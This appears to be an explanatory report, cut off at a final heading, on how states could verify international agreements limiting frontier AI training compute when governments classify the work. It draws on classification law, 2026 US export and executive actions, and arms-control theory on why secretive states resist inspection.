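# Classified Frontier AI and the Verification of International Agreements

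## What do classification and verification mean for frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies have built most of them so far, but major powers increasingly see the technology as a national-security priority, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. A government that takes this view might classify the most advanced work, or move it into a state project, meaning development that the government owns, directs or pays for under contract. Governments might also want agreements on how far and how fast to develop such systems, and few would limit their own development on a rival's promise alone. If frontier AI work becomes a state secret, can other states still check compliance with an agreement about it, and how?

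This difficulty would arise even if no one were running a secret programme. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state without one would still have to convince its rivals that it has none, and it may be unwilling to open the military sites they would want to inspect. No state has yet verified an agreement on frontier AI, so the evidence comes from arms control, where inspectors have entered secret chemical, nuclear and missile sites, and from technical proposals that engineers have mostly not yet built or tested under attack.

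### Classification

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people whom it has cleared and who need to know it. Most states sort their secrets into levels by the harm that disclosure would do. American officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Chinese law also has three levels.

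A government grants a clearance when it finds, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. The person must also need the particular information for their work. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of approved people. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains the cooling at a military data centre may have no right to know what its computers are doing. A foreign inspector lacks even a clearance and, in the host government's view, has no need to know.

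Almost any fact about an AI project could fall under these rules. The obvious candidates are the training methods and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A government might also classify the purpose of the work, the number of chips at a site, or the site's existence.

Trade secrecy protects most frontier AI work today and is less strict than classification. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner chooses whom to tell, normally under a confidentiality contract. A competitor who works out the same thing independently breaks no law, and a court or regulator can often order the owner to disclose it. Only the government can lift the restrictions on classified information, and an employee who discloses it without permission risks prison.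 A government that has signed an international agreement can, given the right laws, order a company to admit inspectors. At a classified site, that government would be ordering the release of its own secrets, which gives it a strong reason not to.

### Verification

Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and judging that evidence. *Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008), by a panel of government experts, gives much the same definition and adds that the aim is to detect a violation early enough for the other parties to deal with it. The United States has treated an arms-control treaty as effectively verifiable if it was confident, without needing to be certain, that it would detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in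 Arms Control* (2011).

Verification normally begins with a declaration, a party's formal statement of its sites, equipment or activities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the owners and users of large AI clusters declare both the machines and what they ran on them. A declaration gives the other side something definite to check. It also makes lying riskier, because one contradictory fact from any source can expose the lie.

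Much of the monitoring relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used to check on other states without their help. States would run these systems with or without a treaty, since they supply ordinary intelligence, but a treaty can add a promise not to interfere with them. Many arms-control agreements contain such a promise, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would extend it to AI.

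On-site inspection, by contrast, needs the host's consent, since foreign or international inspectors visit a place where an agreement applies. During the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia carried out 17 in the United States, all at agreed kinds of facility. The two sides also exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. Some treaties also let one party demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice at a site it suspects, declared or not. For AI, the visit itself poses no great technical problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, lists data centre inspections as something states could begin now, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

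Analysts then put the evidence together, and somebody has to decide what it means. The Congressional Research Service describes this judgement as more political than technical, because treaty language is sometimes unclear and the evidence nearly always is. An international body may do the checking, but the UN panel left the final assessment to the states. If they conclude a party has broken the agreement, they can ask for an explanation, bring the matter to a treaty commission, change their own forces, or withdraw. For AI, Baker and colleagues add options such as demanding closer inspection or a temporary halt at particular clusters.

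According to the Congressional Research Service's report, the facts needed to verify a treaty are often fewer and more specific than those an intelligence service would like to have. This difference is important for secret sites. An inspector can verify a limit on the number of missiles by counting them, without learning how their guidance systems work. Whether inspectors could verify an AI agreement without learning other secrets depends on what the agreement regulates.

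### Why proposals start from computing power

Most proposals regulate the computing that goes into a model. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model, in which thousands of these chips work together for weeks or months. The size of a run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Writers use "compute" for both this total and the speed of the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that an agreement could limit either one. A limit on the total applies to a particular run, while a limit on speed applies to a cluster of chips regardless of how its owner uses it.

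Computing power became the usual target partly because it predicted how well models would perform. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that researchers found models gained abilities fairly regularly as developers trained them with more computing and data, so policymakers could use computing as a proxy for performance and leave smaller developers alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives practical reasons too, arguing that frontier AI requires large amounts of computing, that the facilities are big enough to detect, that chips are physical goods which a state can withhold, and that their number and speed are measurable. It adds that the industry is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

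Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because the alternatives look worse. Electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for it all, and data and algorithms take up so little space that searching for them would be far more intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which assumes that governments play a major part in AI projects, proposes following chips from the factory instead of looking for suspicious buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, while fewer than 20 plants make the leading chips. This argument is weaker for chips already sold, because no central register of them existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and a lost chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment at a distance.

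### An invented example

It helps to have one case with numbers in it. The following is invented, and later sections return to it.

Two rival states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. (The figure is the one that a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used as its trigger for reporting.) One of the two states has a classified site with 100,000 AI chips. Each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, "useful" because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and never reach their advertised speed. This is about what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves at 40% of its peak. The site as a whole then delivers

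100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and a run at the threshold takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The site draws about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers, network and cooling. That is roughly what 125,000 American homes draw on average. The scale is realistic, since Baker and colleagues estimated that frontier development used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

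An inspector who came once a year could easily miss the run, which might begin and end between visits. The site could complete about twelve such runs in a year, so a single run would use only 8% of its annual capacity, and an inspector who had accounted for 90% of the chips' time still could not rule it out. The number of chips does limit a violator, however, because the same run would take almost eight years with 1,000 chips.

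Baker and colleagues divide the rival's task into four checks: that the declared runs happened as described, that they had whatever properties the agreement requires, that no undeclared runs took place on known clusters, and that no unknown clusters are large enough to matter. A regime is roughly as strong as the weakest check. The invented agreement requires only declarations, so verifying it depends mostly on the search for undeclared runs and clusters. If the rival knows about the classified site, it needs to learn what the chips have been used for. If it does not, it has to find the site first, or find that 100,000 chips are missing from where they should be.

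### Where the measure falls short

States worry about what AI systems can do, which a FLOP count measures only indirectly. FLOP counts are becoming a less reliable guide to capability, partly because algorithms are improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At the low figure, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The site in the example could train it in a little over three days and, under the agreement, would not have to declare it. At the high figure, the site could train the same model in less than twelve hours just one year from now. This range is too wide to help negotiators much in deciding how often to lower a threshold, but even at the low figure,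 a fixed threshold would be obsolete within a few years.

Inference, the running of a finished model, also weakens the connection between training compute and capability. Developers can get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each question, with no further training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to how this might affect training thresholds. Additional training that teaches models to reason at length also improves them a great deal with little computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the computing used for the original model. A rule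 based on total FLOP would hardly register the change.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published scores and found that a model with a tenth of another's training compute needed about 25 times as much inference to match it. (The token counts given for GPQA Diamond, 1.6 million against 111,300, give a ratio of about 14.) The gains from inference also levelled off, and models with more training stayed ahead at any given amount of inference. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain usable. The analysis is simple, and it comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty built on such thresholds, but the levelling-off appeared in every period examined. This suggests that the loophole in the example is limited. The state could keep each run at 10^25 FLOP, declare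 nothing, and use its 100,000 chips for inference to recover part of the lost ability.

Epoch AI suggests using computing power to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and judging their abilities by other means. That seems right, though it is harder to apply at a classified site, where the host wants to avoid that closer look. Lowering the threshold over time would also help, but it would cover smaller clusters and therefore more sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely, and see verification as a way to watch the frontier while states prepare defences.

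Timing also matters because a project is largest during training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Copies of the weights are easy to make, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a state has deleted them all. An agreement reached after the classified site had finished training would therefore have to deal with a model that could be almost anywhere.

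## How can a government make frontier AI work secret, and how far has this gone?

No American law lets officials declare a private company's AI model a state secret just because it is powerful. Several laws, most written for other technologies, allow some secrecy, but only some cover work that a company funds itself. If the invented site with 100,000 chips were in the United States and a company had built it with its own money, the company could largely decide what to tell the public about it. If the Department of Defense had paid for it, officials could classify what it trained, how many chips it had, and possibly its existence.

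### The American legal routes

Officials classify most American secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official with the authority to classify must find that the information belongs to one of eight subject categories, and that its disclosure could damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. AI fits the categories easily, since they include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But the order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a training method that a company develops with its investors' money would normally not qualify. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research with no clear link to national security, or anything else in order to restrain competition.

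A president could rewrite this order, but the new version would do little to bind a private company. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create compulsory rules or penalties unless it uses powers Congress has already granted. One such power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

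A company can also accept secrecy by contract. Under the federal rules for classified industrial work (32 CFR part 117), a company whose contract involves classified information must first obtain a clearance for its facility, and officials check whether foreigners own or influence the company. Its staff also need clearances, which normally only American citizens can get. The contracting agency then attaches to the contract a specification of which parts of the work are classified and at what level.

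Under the same rules, the government can classify work that a contractor does on its own account only if the work contains classified information that the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A company could therefore run a classified project for the armed forces and an unclassified frontier laboratory side by side. Keeping the two apart would be harder if the same researchers worked on both, because anything they carried over from the classified project would still be classified.

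The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much stricter within its subject. It defines "restricted data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, or the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The data is restricted even if no official has classified it, regardless of who funded the work. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with freedom of the press.

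The act affects AI work only when it involves nuclear matters. Read literally, the act would make a correct bomb design restricted data even if a company's model had derived it from public papers. It does not cover training methods or weights in general. Congress could create a similar category for AI but has not done so.

Invention secrecy orders can also cover privately funded work, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation, and risks prison for disobeying. AI companies can avoid an order by not applying for a patent, and most protect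 their best methods as trade secrets anyway, so the act probably covers little of what a rival state would want to know.

Of the available routes, export controls reach furthest into private work. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad, regardless of who paid to develop them. Its regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule.

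An export control does not classify technology, so Americans can still receive it without a clearance. The regulations also mostly exempt information that its owner has published. But under the rule on deemed exports, a foreign inspector would need a licence to see controlled model technology, even at an ordinary company site.

### The export directive of June 2026

The government used such a letter on 12 June 2026 against Anthropic, an American AI company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence to export or re-export the company's Mythos and Fable models or transfer them within a foreign country. It covered all foreign persons, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm called the step unprecedented. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had issued a rule covering the weights of some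 large unpublished models, but that May it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to a restriction on foreigners by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. By Anthropic's account, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* summarises, officials were worried about a way to get round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The company considered the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

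The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, according to Stratfor, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted users. It added that it did not want this to become the long-term practice. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

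The episode lasted 18 days, and both models stayed in private hands. It showed that the government could, at very short notice, bar a company's foreign staff from the company's most advanced work without classifying any of it. De Mooy notes that customers had no warning and that nobody had published the criteria for imposing or lifting such a restriction.

### Executive Order 14409 and the withheld framework

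Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order that did call for classification. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instructs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process", or standard set of tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.

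The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order rules out using this section of the order to require a licence for developing or releasing models.

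A classified benchmark easily fits the older rules, because the government produces the tests and results itself. The model remains the company's property, and the order requires the government to protect the company's intellectual property and confidentiality. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, not the amount of computing used in training, which most proposals for international agreements would limit.

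On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the benchmarking and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. In the order, "classified" applies to the process that sets the threshold, and the text does not mention the status of the threshold separately. The administration still withheld the framework, and the official told Axios that the absence of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

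Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, a covered model would be kept in a high-security environment, with restrictions on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. If these accounts are right, the review begins after most of the training is over and gives the government little reason to classify the earlier development work.

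Axios reported that the White House did not let participants at an early-August meeting scan or photograph the framework. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The official's remark is hardly an explanation, and Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether national security was the reason for withholding the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* offers a better argument than the government did, namely that detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers judge and improve their own systems. That is a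 good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the rules on who must submit a model, how long the review lasts and who gets early access.

The critics mostly accept this distinction. De Mooy concedes that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. The objection is that outsiders cannot tell what triggers a review, when it must end, who gets access, or how a developer could appeal. De Mooy compares the framework with older export controls. Under those, the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. The same approach could work for AI, with a public threshold based on computing or capability determining which models undergo a classified test. Publishing the threshold would also give other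 states something definite to negotiate about.

Campus Technology reports that five Democratic senators took a similar position in a letter of 3 August. They asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, and warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that in September a coalition from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected more bluntly, saying that the most important technology in the world should not have "secret, voluntary rules".

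Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed its author's prediction that the order would make approval compulsory in practice. The government does have other means of pressure, including contracts and the export controls it had just used. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more favourable, welcoming the benchmark as a sturdier basis for model review than President Biden's 2023 order. Semafor also criticised the secrecy, but suspected that the government did not yet have much of a method to keep secret.

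### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump put intelligence and defence officials in charge of a wider review of AI policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the creation of a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Clayton, whose office oversees the American intelligence agencies, leads the group with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary responsible for technology.

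The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to set up a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The White House says the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. No decision to classify the companies' research has since been announced.

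The choice of leaders worries some observers more than anything the group has done. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the choice shows the administration treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. The reporting system could add to that secrecy, even though it requires companies to disclose more, because an agency's own analysis of an incident is government-produced and can be classified if it meets the other conditions.

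The government has also become less open about unclassified work. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to the same Associated Press report, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. De Mooy wrote in August that the administration had reportedly told the centre, within days of signing Executive Order 14409, to stop publishing its assessments. Some people think the closer connection to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money.

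### What is classified in the United States so far

The classified part consists mainly of the government's own tests, the threshold for covered models and some uses of AI. In 2024 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies on a cloud disconnected from the internet. Anthropic announced in 2025 that agencies were already using its Claude Gov models in classified environments. In June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It tells agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff. It also tells agencies to help protect data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

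When an agency runs a commercial model on a classified network, its questions, the answers and the purpose of the work can all be classified, but the original model does not become secret, and the company goes on selling it to the public. If the agency trains its copy further on classified documents, the new weights may contain classified information, in which case the agency would have to protect them accordingly, even though the company keeps an unclassified version.

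Most model development remains outside this system. Companies still choose their training methods, pay for most of the computing and decide how much to reveal. They closely guard much of this information as trade secrets. Officials have withheld the White House framework and the list of trusted partners without classifying them, so this administration or a later one could publish them without declassifying anything.

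### China

Chinese law gives officials more room than American law does to classify a company's work. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in February 2024, defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that the authorities have designated by legal procedure, and that are restricted to a limited group for a limited time. The subjects it lists include science and technology, defence, and economic development. Unlike the American rule, the definition does not require that the government own or control the information, or have had it produced.

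The Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy, revised in 2015, set more detailed rules for research. They allow research to be classified if a leak would weaken national defence or public security, reduce the country's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back its long-term development, or harm its reputation and foreign relations. The competitiveness criterion could cover almost any important advance in AI. An organisation that produces such a result but has no power to classify it must first protect it, then apply to a higher body, the responsible ministry or the provincial science department. The procedure also applies to individuals whose results have proved mature and reliable. A private AI company might therefore have to submit its own discovery for classification. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has done so for a frontier model, because the authorities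 do not publish a full list of what they have classified.

China can also call on companies for help without classifying their work. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and universities to supply the armed forces.

Procurement records show that many private Chinese technology companies supply the armed forces. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts from Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from the same centre, covered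 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and again found private companies and civilian universities among the winners. Both studies rely on notices that the buyers published, so they miss the most secret purchases. They also provide more evidence about how the armed forces use AI than about who trains frontier models for them.

The evidence about leading Chinese developers is thinner. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not independently verify the records. DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign governments can download and test them. Testing reveals a good deal about what a model can do, but not how many chips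 the company has or what else it is training.

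## Why do states that keep secrets resist inspection?

A government that keeps inspectors out of a classified AI site may be breaking an agreement, or it may be complying but worried about what else the inspectors would learn. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory on that worry in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that states often refuse inspection because an inspector who can see that a base holds no banned missiles may also see how to attack it. This is their explanation for why rivals run expensive arms races when both should gain by agreeing on the likely outcome and saving the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because an honest state could let the other side look.

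### The argument in symbols

Let m be the level of monitoring. At 0 the rival relies on its own satellites and spies, and at 10 its inspectors can go anywhere at any time. Let p(m) be the chance that monitoring detects a violation, C the cost of detection to the violator, and G the gain from cheating. A state has no reason to cheat if

p(m) × C ≥ G.

Coe and Vaynman call the need for enough monitoring the transparency requirement. But inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance, which costs the host some security, S(m). If the agreement is worth B to the host before this loss, the host will accept it only if

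B ≥ S(m).

This is a simple form of their security requirement. A deal needs some level of monitoring that meets both requirements.

Suppose the government that runs the invented site with 100,000 chips would gain 30 units of security by cheating, would lose 60 if the rival found out, and values the agreement at 40. These numbers are also invented. The rival then needs at least a 50% chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. If satellites and spies give it a 10% chance, and each step of monitoring adds 8 percentage points, then p(m) = 0.1 + 0.08m, and detection reaches 50% at m = 5.

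If a company runs the site and does only commercial work there, each step of monitoring might do the government 5 units of harm. The government can then accept any level up to 8, and levels from 5 to 8 support a deal. If the government classifies the site and adds military and intelligence work, each step might do 10 units of harm, and the government can accept no level above 4. At level 4, the rival would detect only 42% of violations, so the expected penalty for a violation would be about 25, less than the gain of 30. No level of monitoring would then support a deal, even if the government fully intends to comply.

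The original model is a repeated bargaining game in which one state may try to arm, with some chance of success in each round, and the other may offer it concessions, attack it, or arm in response. In the game, success becomes public at once, whereas a state could finish a banned training run and keep the AI model secret. The game also leaves out false alarms, which would weaken a deal because a state might suffer the penalty even if it complied.

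The largest simplification is that S(m) counts each lost secret as a direct harm to the host. In the original model, exposure harms the host only in a war or an arms race, and the host refuses monitoring when it expects the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. The simplification suits AI fairly well, since a rival that learns a training method can use it without attacking anyone. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the game to two states that both arm and monitor, and shows that no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either of them.

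### How well the theory fits past cases

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest case. United Nations inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office responsible for concealing it. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was meanwhile trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. They could not have learned this from the pattern of refusals at the time, since a government hiding weapons might have protected the same places.

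Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not to know. If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France, which wanted inspectors in Germany, might also have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers still limited large warships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them.

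Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that the trade-off troubled negotiators in very different settings. It is harder to tell how often the trade-off decided the outcome. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of it inspection could have prevented.

There are other explanations. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three aims governments have had in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government seeking advantage may reject a perfectly verifiable deal because its terms favour the other side. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit anything they consider critical. It adds that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations, which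 in the model means a lower C. If a detected violator lost 40 units instead of 60, the rival would need a 75% chance of detection, and even the company's site would narrowly fail.

### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to identify which technologies make the trade-off severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might discover. They assessed 24 military technologies, some of which changed position on these variables over time.

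| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspectors or restricted access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone". Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which fall in this zone, failed in the late 1970s and 1980s, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. It is just as hard to tell whether a nuclear plant is civilian or military, but an inspector at one learns little about a country's army or air force. In 1967, West German officials worried about industrial espionage by inspectors, but not about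 military secrets outside the nuclear programme.

They also place AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to differ only in their code, and armies and industries to use AI for many purposes. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of the technology itself, although states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their forecast about AI goes beyond their data, which exclude components such as microprocessors. It also concerns AI systems, while most proposals for an agreement would limit the computing in data centres.

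Large data centres are easier to identify than software. If an agreement covered every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to separate civilian from military work. They would still have to tell one large run from several small ones, or from inference, which is difficult from outside the building.

Integration is the greater problem. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. An agreement on the size of runs would therefore put data centres closer to warships than to cyber weapons, while one that depended on the purpose of the work would put them in the dead zone.

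Classification usually makes both variables worse. A secret project publishes fewer papers and job advertisements, so outsiders have less to check their observations against. In the example, if the rival's chance of detection without inspectors fell from 10% to zero, the level of monitoring it needed would rise from 5 to 6.25. Inspectors would also see more secrets on each visit. Coe and Vaynman expect a harder trade-off in a closed state whose armed forces own the relevant sites than in an open one where civilian firms own them.

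However, the range of work done at a site may matter as much as whether the site is classified. A government could train its most advanced models at a classified site used only for training, and do its intelligence analysis elsewhere. Inspectors at the training site might learn less about the government's armed forces than they would at a commercial data centre with a military customer.

### Better analysis and "adequate" verification

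Better technology may not make agreements easier, because, as Daley, a Canadian professor of AI, argues, better analysis tools improve both detection and espionage. He considers an agreement much like the one in the example, between the United States and China. A series of reports can show how often a laboratory experiments, even if it reveals no details of any run. Records of chip failures can show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts can combine both with satellite pictures and data on power use and hiring, and store it all until they have better tools.

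In the model, p(m) and S(m) both rise with the level of monitoring. Suppose a new tool adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection at every level. The rival then needs a level of only 3.75 at the classified site, and the government can accept 4, so a deal becomes possible. But if the tool also makes S(m) rise by 12 units per step instead of 10, the government will accept no more than 3.3, which is too low for a deal. Daley does not measure which effect is larger in practice.

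Daley also expects the two sides to make the problem worse by reacting to each other. The host fears espionage and supplies less data, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which makes the host more afraid.

Technical evidence can't settle how much certainty those politicians should demand. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, studied the nuclear test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. By Daley's account, her history shows that instruments limit what anyone can claim, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and neither based its number on seismology. Opponents of a test ban also stressed that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality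 depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that helped its case.

According to a description of Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019), she also criticises treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilise deterrence. The standard of verification matters a great deal in the example. If the rival's legislature insisted on a 90% chance of detection instead of 50%, monitoring would have to reach 10. The government would then lose 50 units even at the company's site, which is more than the agreement is worth.

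*The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, likewise found the political problems more serious than the technical ones. It offered the partial reassurance that technical problems, once solved, stay solved. That is less true of AI, because better algorithms can make a computing threshold irrelevant even if it is well monitored.

### Where technology could help

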